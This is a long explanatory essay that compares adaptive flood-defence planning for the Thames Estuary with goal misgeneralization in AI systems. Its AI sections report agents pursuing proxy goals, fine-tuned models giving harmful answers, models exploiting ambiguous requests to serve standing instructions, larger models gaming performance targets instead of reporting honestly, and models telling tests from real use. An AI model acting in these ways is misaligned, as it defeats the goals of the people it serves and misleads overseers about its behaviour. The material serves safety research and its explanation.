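DAPP follows the same logic, but in less favourable conditions. An excavation crew measures the wall it is worried about, gets an answer within days, and usually has the struts on site. Flood planners watch a noisy environment for decades, and their response may be a new barrier whose funding has not been approved.

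### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

After the North Sea flood of 1953, Britain took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and its accompanying defences. The barrier is a row of movable gates across the river in east London that operators close against dangerous tides. It works with more than 300 kilometres of fixed defences and nine other large barriers and control structures.

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, started planning early because the next major upgrade could take as long as the last one. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) described the method, and the agency published the plan in 2012. Reeder later looked back on it in *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* (Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues, 2017). The planners' main assumption was a 90-centimetre rise in water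 levels by 2100. They also prepared options for a worst case of 2.7 metres and considered rises beyond 5 metres, where they expected adaptation to reach its limits.

The planners had to deal with two effects of a rising sea, the first being higher storm surges. The barrier can hold back higher surges than the existing defences can, and its limit rises further if operators turn its gates beyond their normal closed position or let floodwater into storage areas. Past that point London needs a new barrier or a barrage, a more permanent structure with locks for ships.

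The second effect is that ordinary high tides force the barrier to close more often. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that frequent closures make the barrier less reliable by leaving too little time for maintenance. In 2008 the planners set the limit at 70 closures a year. The remedy is to raise the upstream river walls so operators can leave the gates open on moderately high tides. The average sea level therefore largely determines when London must raise its upstream walls, while the height of extreme surges determines when it must raise the downstream ones.

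For each threshold, the planners listed possible measures and estimated each one's lead time, the time from deciding on it until it takes effect. They then projected when the indicator would reach the threshold and subtracted the lead time to get a "decision point", the latest date for a decision. If the projection was uncertain, they moved the date earlier. They wanted to monitor the condition of the defences, building on the floodplain, the loss of tidal habitat and public attitudes, as well as sea level, surges and river flow.

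Ramsbottom and Reeder worked through an example of what would happen if both the average sea level and surge levels rose faster than planned.

| Decision | Planned date | Date with a faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream defences | 2030 | 2015 |
| Raise upstream defences | 2070 | 2055 |
| Improve the Thames Barrier | 2070 | 2050 |
| Build a barrage | 2120 | 2090 |

These dates were only an illustration, but the agency has since had to move real ones. It reviews its monitoring data every five years and updates the plan at least every ten. The first review, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), covered ten indicators. The second, in 2021, found that the sea in the estuary had risen by 3.6 mm a year since 1990, compared with a baseline trend of 1.4 mm (Hatchwell, *Stop Press*, 2021). The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade*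 (2021) gave the projected rise as up to 1.15 metres. Even counting from 1990, a steady 3.6 mm a year would add only 0.40 metres by 2100, so most of that projection comes from an expected acceleration.

The agency completed its first full update in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes:

- The deadline for raising the upstream defences moved from 2065 to 2050. The downstream deadline stayed at 2040, but the agency now allows 10 to 15 years for planning that work instead of 5.
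- The deadline for deciding what should replace or upgrade the barrier moved from 2050 to 2040.
- The 2012 plan had favoured two options, upgrading the barrier where it stands or building a new one at Long Reach. A new economic review found that the costs and benefits of all the options had become much closer, so the agency kept all of them open.

The barrier decision is now due ten years earlier because the agency allows 30 years instead of 20 to approve and build the replacement. The deadline for having the chosen option working is still 2070. An error in the lead time can matter as much as an error in the climate forecast, and planners can reduce it by checking how long similar projects took, such as the first barrier, which took 30 years.

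The barrier itself may also wear out sooner than planned. On August 17, 2026, the Russian news agency РИА Новости, in *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), relayed a *Financial Times* story in which unnamed officials said the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Operators had closed it more than 220 times, including 50 times in 2013–14, and the officials said this heavy use had worn it faster and interfered with repairs. They expected 50 closures a year by 2035. The Environment Agency had added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to the plan's main web page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), on August 6, 2026.

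If those officials are right and a replacement takes 30 years, the decision is due between 2020 and 2030, and deciding in 2040 would be 10 to 20 years too late. The limit of 70 closures a year would also have been too high. To gain time, the Environment Agency will stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods so that it lasts longer, according to the agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary*.

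### When does the next step have to start?

Ramsbottom and Reeder allow for uncertainty by deciding earlier, but they have no separate term for the years it takes to establish that a change has really happened. Adding this detection delay, and expressing the result as a sea level instead of a date, gives

trigger = threshold − rate of change × (lead time + detection delay).

Suppose a barrier stops giving enough protection once the sea has risen by 0.90 metres. The sea is rising by 8 mm a year, a replacement takes 25 years, and engineers need 10 years of measurements to confirm that the sea has passed a given level. Then

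trigger = 0.90 − 0.008 × (25 + 10) = 0.62 metres.

The engineers take ten years to confirm that the sea has risen past 0.62 metres. By then it has reached 0.70 metres, and the city decides to build a replacement. The replacement opens 25 years later, just as the sea reaches 0.90 metres.

At 15 mm a year, the trigger falls to 0.90 − 0.015 × 35 = 0.375 metres. The sea now passes it 25 years after the rise began, instead of 78, so the time the city has to decide falls proportionally much more than the trigger does.

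The next table compares three ways of timing the replacement. In the first, the city expects a rise of 8 mm a year and fixes the opening date in advance. In the second, it uses the 0.62-metre trigger and never revises it. In the third, it adjusts the trigger to the actual rate. All figures are years since the rise began.

| Actual rise per year | Replacement needed | Ready with a fixed date | Ready with a fixed trigger | Ready with a revised trigger |
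|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 225 | 113 | 190 | 225 |
| 8 mm | 113 | 113 | 113 | 113 |
| 15 mm | 60 | 113 | 76 | 60 |

If the sea rises fast, the fixed trigger leaves the city without enough protection for 16 years, compared with 53 for the fixed date. Even when both are based on the same wrong forecast, the trigger is much better because a faster-rising sea reaches the trigger level sooner.

The revised trigger is always on time in the table because the rate is constant and the city knows it. A real city has to predict the rate for the next 35 years, and past measurements may not be enough to do that. Putting the Thames estuary's 3.6 mm a year into the formula gives a trigger of about 0.77 metres, which would be much too high if the rise sped up to 15 mm a year. If the rate starts at 8 mm a year and grows by 0.1 mm every year, the extra rise over 35 years is about 0.06 metres and the trigger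 falls to 0.56 metres.

A cautious city could assume the fastest plausible rise. If it set the trigger for 15 mm a year and the sea rose only 8 mm a year, the replacement would be ready about 31 years early. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, waiting until it was needed would have cut the cost in today's money by about two-thirds. A cheaper precaution is to shorten the lead time by preparing designs and securing land early, as Ramsbottom and Reeder suggest. Cutting the lead time from 25 years to 15 raises the trigger for the fast case from 0.375 to 0.525 metres, which gives the city ten more years before it has to commit.

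Infrequent reviews add to the statistical delay in detecting a change. If an agency looks at its data every five years, a change that becomes clear in the data just after one review may go unnoticed for almost five years.

### What goes wrong in practice?

The most basic difficulty is that measurements are noisy, so the signal a plan waits for may arrive too late. Bloemen and colleagues, who worked on the Thames plan and its Dutch counterpart, the Delta Programme, report that even rapid climate change could take three to four decades to show up reliably in measurements of peak river flow. Noise also gives trend tests on flood records low power. If the detection delay in the fast example were 35 years, the trigger would be 0.90 − 0.015 × (25 + 35) = 0. The city would have to start at once, and monitoring would not help with the decision.

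One response is to monitor something much less erratic than flood peaks, such as sea level. Researchers have also suggested that falling summer flows in the Rhine might give early warning of changes in its floods. An indicator like this works only if it changes together with the floods, which planners would have to establish from physics or models because the flood record is too noisy to confirm it. Ramsbottom and Reeder also advised planners to keep in close touch with climate scientists, because monitoring might reveal a change too late. Allison, Haasnoot and colleagues (2021), in *Literature review on an adaptive approach to flood and coastal risk management*, conclude that pathways suit coasts, where the sea rises gradually, better than inland places where heavy rain causes floods more or less at random.

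Sometimes the problem is the objective rather than the measurement. Dutch planners tried to work out when their freshwater measures would reach tipping points, but had to suspend the work because the government's goals were too vague. They didn't need tipping points for beach erosion, because the Netherlands protects its coast by adding sand offshore and can change the amount every year.

A second objection is lock-in, which occurs when early choices make later ones much harder or more expensive. Adaptive plans usually begin with small improvements to the existing system and leave big changes for later. Bloemen and colleagues warn that each improvement adds to the money invested in the old system, which makes people more reluctant to replace it. A city that has just raised its river walls for the third time may be unwilling to build the new barrier that would have made the last two rounds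 unnecessary. Other people's investments also limit later choices. A new port on the Thames needed free access for ships, which restricted where a future barrier could go.

Planners can reduce lock-in through design. Ramsbottom and Reeder recommended foundations strong enough for higher walls, barriers that engineers can later convert into barrages, and land set aside for future defences. Bloemen and colleagues would also write off interim works over a shorter period, or choose measures meant to last only a few decades. They want planners to compare the cost of whole pathways, including the cost of switching. But discounting makes a large switching cost in 2080 look small today, so this comparison can still favour the route that leads to lock-in.

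When a planner delays a decision to keep options open, other people may adapt more slowly. Farmers who don't know whether the government will supply more fresh water can't tell whether to invest in crops that need it. If the government ruled out the extra supply, some would switch to salt-tolerant crops or buy equipment to purify water.

Institutions may also fail to act when the trigger arrives. Governments have often made drastic changes to flood defences only after a disaster, as Britain did after the 1953 flood, and a measurement that reaches its trigger level puts less pressure on a minister than a flood does. Responsibility can also become unclear over the decades. When the Dutch programme handed its work back to ministries and local authorities, 43% of survey respondents worried about whether it would remain able to adapt. Allison and colleagues found that monitoring elsewhere had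 suffered from poor guidance, lack of money and confusion about who was responsible.

The usual response is to settle as much as possible in advance. The Dutch parliament approved the strategy in 2014, along with €17 billion up to 2028, and a permanent group of experts now watches for approaching tipping points. Britain's Environment Agency has published intermediate deadlines, with a review of the barrier options due by 2030 and a decision by 2040. These arrangements make a missed deadline visible, but they don't force a future government to pay for a barrier. The agency did bring its deadlines forward in 2023, which is some evidence that monitoring can change a plan. Nobody will know for years whether monitoring can also get a multi-billion-pound structure built in London before a flood.

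The last objection is that flexibility costs money. A city that reserves land for a future barrier can't build houses on it, and foundations built to support a higher wall are wasted if nobody ever raises it. The Environment Agency aimed for benefits of about eight times the cost across its flood programme, which makes it hard to fund an option that may never be needed. Real options analysis, which puts a price on flexibility, was too complex for many of the Dutch planners.

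A rough calculation is often enough, though. In the flood wall example, the stronger foundations were worth buying once the chance of severe change passed about 5%. When the extra cost is larger or the change is less likely, a simple fixed design may be better.

### Do adaptive plans outperform fixed ones?

Planners can't carry out both an adaptive plan and a fixed plan for London and compare the results. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that following a single plan over time can't prove that a planning method works unless a competing plan runs alongside it. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from simulations.

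Those results generally favour adaptive plans when the future is very uncertain. Adaptive plans did better in the studies of southern California and the Colorado River, but a fixed plan did better in the airport experiment when the range of future demand was narrow. Simulations may overstate the benefits of adaptive plans, because a simulated agency always follows its rule for when to act.

The evidence from real programmes is mostly participants' opinions. In a 2013 survey of 645 people at the Delta Programme's annual congress, 72% agreed that the programme had connected short-term decisions with long-term goals, but only 47% viewed favourably its use of pathways to make later switches easier. The planners who worked on the strategies rated pathways 4.6 out of 5 for bringing long-term goals into short-term decisions, but found tipping points among the hardest parts to apply. An official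 evaluation in 2016 concluded that it was too early to judge what adaptivity had added during implementation.

Allison and colleagues go further and call adaptation pathways "the most effective tool available" for managing risk over long periods of uncertainty. Their review covers a lot of literature, but two of its four authors, Haasnoot and Reeder, had helped develop the approach. Its evidence is strongest on collaboration and public support, which help get a plan adopted but don't show that the approach prevents more floods per pound spent.

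One comparison from Britain favors a simple rule over adaptive guidance. Bloemen and colleagues cite research by Kuklicke and Demeritt on two official ways of allowing for climate change. For rivers, engineers added 20% to peak flows, a figure that experts regarded as a stopgap at best. For the sea, they followed more sophisticated guidance that officials could update as the science improved. The 20% rule was quite effective in changing local flood plans, while the adaptive guidance made institutions more anxious about whether and how to act.

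## Why would a capable AI system pursue the wrong goal under new conditions?

An AI system can work well towards a goal its developers never intended, because more than one goal usually fits the behaviour that they reward in training. The learning process settles on one of these goals, and the developers may not find out which until conditions change. A flood barrier can be too low or close too late, but it can't work well for a purpose its builders never had.

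### How several goals fit the same training

Shah and colleagues explain that when several sets of network weights score equally well in training, the one that training finds depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights. It also depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its learning algorithm to reach some solutions more easily than others.

According to Langosco and colleagues, an agent can misgeneralize its goal only if two conditions hold. First, training must be varied enough to teach skills that work in new places, because otherwise the agent may just memorise a sequence of moves and act incompetently elsewhere. Second, a proxy goal must be correlated with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Neither condition is unusual. They expect learning to favour a proxy that depends on simpler features than the intended goal or that the agent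 achieves more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love.

A changing world makes this problem worse, because some conditions never vary in training. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. She always met her friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" led to the same behaviour until the pandemic began. Suppose training held 100 such conditions fixed, and each independently has a 1% chance of changing in a given year. The chance that at least one changes within a year is then 63%, the same as the chance of at least one 100-year flood in a century. Most changes wouldn't make the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour, but a developer who doesn't know what the proxy is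 can't tell which ones would.

### The coin, maze and key experiments

Researchers had discussed this possibility informally since at least 2016, but Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it in trained agents. They adapted games from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a few.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only source of points in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. The coin still had some effect on the agent's behavior, since the agent missed it less often than one that couldn't see it would have.

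The researchers then trained other agents with the coin in a random place in a small share of levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The incentive at 2% is surprisingly small, because an agent that only runs to the end and misses the coin in half of those levels loses 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 points per level on average, or 1% of the reward available. The thousands of layouts in ordinary training had not helped, because none of them separated the coin from the end of the level.

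"Run to the end" is only a guess at what the agent learned. The training method uses an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor and critic had learned different proxies, so examining only one would have been misleading about the other.

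A maze experiment based on an idea from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger trained an agent with a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When the cheese was moved, the agent still went to the corner. The agent also relied on location when training placed the cheese anywhere in a small region around the corner, and stopped only when that region was quite large. An agent can therefore keep using an imperfect proxy even when some of its training examples contradict it.

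In a second maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the agent could choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked its way. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in its training showed which they meant.

In the last experiment, called Keys and Chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying.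 Collecting keys was probably easier to learn because it happens more often than opening chests.

Shah and colleagues showed that running an agent for longer can have the same effect. Their agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included time after the monsters were gone, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

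These experiments show that the failure can happen, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers designed many of the known examples to produce the failure.

### When is training ambiguous?

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives a formal account of the problem. It treats an agent as a function that supplies a policy for any set of conditions. Let S be the sets of conditions used in training, U the goal that training rewards, and W some other goal. Training is ambiguous between U and W if, for every s in S,

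the policies that are best for U in s = the policies that are best for W in s.

W diverges substantially from U if, under some conditions, every policy that is best for W does very badly on U. In CoinRun, U is reaching the coin and W is reaching the end of the level. S contains only levels where the coin is at the end, so the two goals diverge when the coin is placed elsewhere.

The paper then proves that if training is ambiguous in this way, and could produce any agent that performs optimally in S, it may produce one that pursues W in new conditions. This is because an agent that follows W outside S is still optimal inside S, so the training score doesn't rule it out.

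This result shows what training could produce, but not how likely that outcome is. A real learning algorithm is more likely to find some high-scoring agents than others, and its inductive biases may favour the intended goal. The definition is also stricter than it needs to be, because the experiments produced wrong goals even where training was not fully ambiguous. In Keys and Chests, for example, an agent that collected keys and never opened a chest would have earned no reward.

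Ambiguity also limits what a developer can infer by watching the agent in training. By Bayes' rule,

odds of the proxy afterwards = odds beforehand × P(behaviour | proxy) / P(behaviour | intended goal).

If an agent would behave the same way whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level, a developer who began with even odds between the two goals still has even odds after watching a million levels. Suppose the coin is then moved and the agent misses it. If an agent pursuing the end of the level misses the coin 60% of the time and one pursuing the coin misses it 5% of the time, that single level raises the odds that the agent is pursuing the end of the level to 12 to 1.

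Training an agent on more levels of the same kind makes it more skilful but provides no further evidence about its goal. This differs from flood estimation, where a longer record improves the estimate if the river's flow statistics are stationary.

### Do early goals survive later training?

Developers usually train a modern AI system in several stages, each with its own data and rewards. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how training in stages affects behaviour in new situations. The agents moved through small random mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, one for every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then gave copies of each agent a second stage of training on one of eight objects, which produced 96 more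 agents, for a total of 108.

To test the agents, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 games. The 24 objects included a colour and two shapes the agents had never been rewarded for reaching, and each of the 276 possible pairs was a separate test environment. Training had never required the agents to choose between two objects, so they might have behaved erratically.

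Instead their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, as chess federations do for players, so that the chance of an agent choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400)).

If object A scores 200 points higher than B, and B scores 200 points higher than C, the agent should choose A over B 76% of the time and A over C 91% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. That figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, including 190 whose training also varied in whether the maze contained a second, unrewarded object.

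Shape usually affected the agents' choices more than colour. Crosses had the most effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least. Early training had lasting effects. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and partly blocked it from learning to value the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

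Brown and Young's method for predicting such effects, called latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million weights with ten numbers that determine how much the agent values each feature. It then simulates how training would change these numbers. In a simplified version where features don't affect one another, each stage changes the value of a feature by

(target value − current value of the goal object) × weight of the feature / total weight of the goal's features.

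As an invented example, suppose shape has a weight of 3, colour has a weight of 1, and training continues until the goal object is worth 1. Training on a red diamond splits this value 3 to 1, so diamonds are worth 0.75 and red is worth 0.25. If the next stage trains on a red cross, red already supplies 0.25, and training adds only the remaining 0.75. Red rises to about 0.44 and crosses reach 0.56, whereas crosses would have reached 0.75 without the first stage. Diamonds stay at 0.75. Given a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent would lean slightly towards the diamond, even though its latest training rewarded only the cross.

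The full model has 57 adjustable parameters, shared by all 298 agents. It correctly predicted the agent's preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, compared with 77.28% for a version that used only the last stage of training. When the researchers left out games in which the agent reached neither object, the figures were 79.03% and 71.69%. These percentages come from the data used to fit the model, but its average error was almost the same on held-out agents. A model fitted only to single-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents much better than guessing. Ignoring the order of the stages lowered accuracy only slightly, to 87.10%, so the order effects were real but small overall.

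This is good evidence that a developer who looks only at the last stage of training can miss part of what an agent will pursue. The effects were also regular enough to predict, which is encouraging. But Brown and Young used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and simple mazes, and trained each agent only once. And in the model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which may not be true of more complicated goals.

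### What do we know about language models?

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an early large language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of dialogues about sums such as x + y − 3. Every example contained exactly two unknowns, and the model was supposed to ask for their values before answering. It handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it often replied "What's 6?" Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering, and the ten examples were consistent with both that goal and the intended one.

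*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many known examples depend on very simple systems. It argues that fewer misgeneralizations remain likely as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations, and that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. This is a fair criticism of extrapolating directly from mazes to advanced AI. But a model that can explain the right goal may still not act on it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent succeeded every time at a task that required fetching a key to open a door. In other tasks, objects that looked like goals but served no purpose still affected its behaviour systematically. The study tentatively suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress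 in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions.

Most recent evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure computer code could also make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It raises the same question as goal misgeneralization, because the examples fit both "write insecure code" and "cause harm", and the model's behaviour shifted partly towards the broader pattern. It isn't strictly goal misgeneralization, though, because the training examples were themselves bad.

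Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether this spread is predictable. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal response to each of 822 questions was to its average response to the training examples. After fine-tuning, another language model graded the answers for harm. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, questions closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They grouped the questions into small batches and reported the result from the best-performing network layer, so the link for individual questions is probably weaker.

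Changing the format of the examples but not their content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, also reduced the rate of misaligned answers, by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues conclude that the effect is a form of generalization from particular data, and reject the popular explanation that the model adopts an evil persona. Part of their evidence is that models merely told to behave badly showed almost no correlation with distance on average. But the individual results varied widely, and one of the four models showed the correlation about as strongly when told to act evil as after fine-tuning.

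Other studies disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well while keeping the model's general behaviour better. This suggests that learning tends towards the broad solution, though a failed search is weak evidence that no alternative exists. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but the apparent reversal depended largely on differences in response length.

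Training on harmless data can also cause these side effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that training a model to take one narrow political stance can give it a broader ideology that the developer didn't choose.

A language model's history also seems to matter, as history did in Brown and Young's mazes. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), an earlier round of fine-tuning made the effects of a later one spread to more contexts, even when the two rounds taught different behaviours. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) found that training on documents can link two behaviours, so that later fine-tuning on one also brings out the other. The link may not show until that later fine-tuning, so a test run beforehand could miss it.

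Together, these studies are fairly strong evidence that language models can generalize from training in ways their developers didn't intend. They are much weaker evidence that a model pursues a stable wrong goal across many situations, as the agent in CoinRun did.

### Why does an incident seldom reveal its cause?

AI developers have disclosed incidents in which deployed agents did things nobody had asked them to do. The same action can have several causes, so these incidents are not necessarily goal misgeneralization. For example, if a user tells an agent to "clear" some notifications, meaning archive them, and the agent deletes them, it may have misunderstood the instruction.

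| Possible cause | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Training rewarded careful handling of messages, but the agent learned to empty the list | It still deletes messages when the instruction clearly says to archive them, and the training reward would score this badly |
| Bad specification | Training rewarded an empty list, however the agent achieved it | The training reward would score the deletion highly |
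| Misread instruction | The agent took "clear" to mean "delete" | It archives the messages when the instruction is clearer |

Misread instructions are common enough to be a serious alternative explanation. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five tasks with ambiguous or contradictory instructions, including some that use the verbs "clear" and "finalize". None of the tested models pointed out the problem to the user. Some avoided harm only because they happened to choose the safer reading.

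But an apparent misreading can also serve another goal. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gave models one goal in their standing instructions, then an ambiguous request from a user with a different aim. In one scenario, a model told to keep as many gold rings as possible could satisfy a request for "some" rings by handing over one. The models tended to choose whichever reading suited their standing instructions. Someone who saw only the reply could easily mistake this for a misunderstanding.

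Langosco and colleagues note that a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on its training reward, so checking an action against that reward should show whether the agent learned the wrong goal or the reward was badly specified. But for language models, the reward often depends on human judgements that are hard to reconstruct. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative from mostly innocent questions and applied this to a harmful one. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings for such questions were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

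A single incident may also be random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates a model's inconsistent errors from its consistent ones, called bias, and divides the bias into two parts:

bias = (behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective).

Only the first part could reflect a wrong goal, but investigators can't separate it from the second part or from chance using a single incident. They would have to repeat the situation many times to remove the effect of chance, and then work out what the training objective would have rewarded. Even repetition may not settle the question, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues.

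### Why is added capability not a safety margin?

Raising a levee makes it safer because water overtops a levee that is too low. Extra capability doesn't make an agent with the wrong goal safer in the same way, because the agent's problem isn't a lack of capability.

A simple calculation shows the difference. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* measures an agent against what would happen if nobody deployed it, and calls its performance detrimental if it does worse than that. Let c be the chance that an agent achieves whatever it pursues, and q the chance that it has learned the wrong goal. If success is worth G with the right goal and costs L with the wrong one, and failure changes nothing, the expected value of deploying it is

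c × [(1 − q) × G − q × L].

If G is 10, L is 40 and q is 30%, the part in brackets is 7 − 12 = −5. Raising c from 50% to 90% changes the expected value from −2.5 to −4.5. More capability makes the expected gain or loss larger, but it can't turn one into the other. The expected value is positive only if q is below G/(G + L), which is 20% here.

The formula may even make capability look better than it is, because it holds L constant. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) adds that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between what developers measure and what they want.

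However, q may fall as systems improve. Shah and colleagues expect larger models and broader training data to help in many cases, and the sceptics' argument about language models depends on the same expectation, but the evidence is mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared smaller and larger models from the same families under pressure to meet a performance target. Some larger models gamed the target where their smaller versions had behaved safely, but in the Qwen3.6 family, the much larger model was markedly safer and more likely to report honestly that it had missed the target.

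Greater capability can therefore come with better goals, but a developer can't count on this the way an engineer counts on an extra metre of levee. A higher score on familiar tasks is evidence about c. To learn about q, the developer needs to test the system in situations where the intended goal and the likely proxies call for different behaviour.

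## Can training make the intended goal survive new conditions?

Developers can make an AI system more likely to learn the intended goal by adding training situations in which pursuing that goal and pursuing a proxy lead to different behavior. Researchers did this in CoinRun by moving the coin in 2% of levels. They knew to move the coin because they already suspected that the agent was running to the end of the level rather than seeking the coin. Developers who don't know the proxy goal can't tell which situations to add.

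*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a program to search for levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, then training the agent on those levels. Planners use the same criterion, minimax regret, to choose between flood walls.

### How a high average score can hide the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning normally aims for the highest average reward over the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a version of the cheese maze in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" usually lead to the same moves.

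In their terms, a level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than a set amount, C, below the best possible score on the intended goal, where scores run from 0 to 1. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β, which is larger, in deployment. Training rarely finds the best policy, so they assume it can stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best.

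Their first theorem is that if

α ≤ ε,

training can stop at a policy that is perfect for the proxy goal in deployment but scores more than β × C below the best possible average on the intended goal. To prove it, they construct a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level. In the non-distinguishing training levels this policy loses nothing. In the distinguishing ones it can lose at most 1 point each, so its average loss is at most α, which is small enough for training to stop there.

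Suppose 1% of the training levels have the cheese away from the corner, and a mouse that always goes to the corner loses 0.8 points in each of them. Its average loss in training is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. If training can stop within 0.02 points of the best average score, it can stop without correcting this behavior. If 90% of the deployment levels have the cheese away from the corner, the mouse's average loss there is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

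With these numbers, average-reward training rules out this policy only if training gets within 0.008 of the best score or if more than 2.5% of the training levels are distinguishing. Even then, some failures can remain. If 10% of the levels are distinguishing and the limit is still 0.02, training can stop at a policy that goes to the wrong place in a quarter of those levels.

Like the earlier proof about ambiguous training, this theorem shows that the wrong goal is possible, but not how likely it is.

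### Minimising the largest regret

A policy's regret in a level is the best possible score there minus the policy's own score, with both scores averaged over chance events. The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 0.8 when it isn't. Its average regret over the training levels is only 0.008, but its largest regret is 0.8. Its policy is therefore nearly perfect if training minimises average regret, but not if training minimises the largest regret.

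Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their second theorem that if a policy's largest expected regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average score is within ε of the best possible for any mix of the levels considered. The proof relies on the agent being able to see which level it is in. A single policy can then do the best thing in each level, so the smallest achievable largest regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level, so its average regret over any mix of levels is also at most ε.

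With ε at 0.02, an acceptable policy loses at most 0.02 in deployment, whether distinguishing levels make up 1% or all of the levels there. An imperfect search for the worst levels weakens the guarantee gradually. If the search always finds levels within 0.05 of the largest regret, the limit rises to 0.07. The researchers also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best for every possible mix must have a largest regret within ε of the smallest achievable.

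In practice, training becomes a game between the agent and an adversary, a program that chooses levels to maximise the agent's regret. AI researchers call this unsupervised environment design. The game is at equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the agent can then solve every solvable level, provided the rewards meet certain conditions. Training may stop before it reaches an equilibrium, but the adversary can still help. If it raises the share of distinguishing levels from 1% to 50%, the corner-seeking mouse's average loss in training rises from 0.008 to 0.4.

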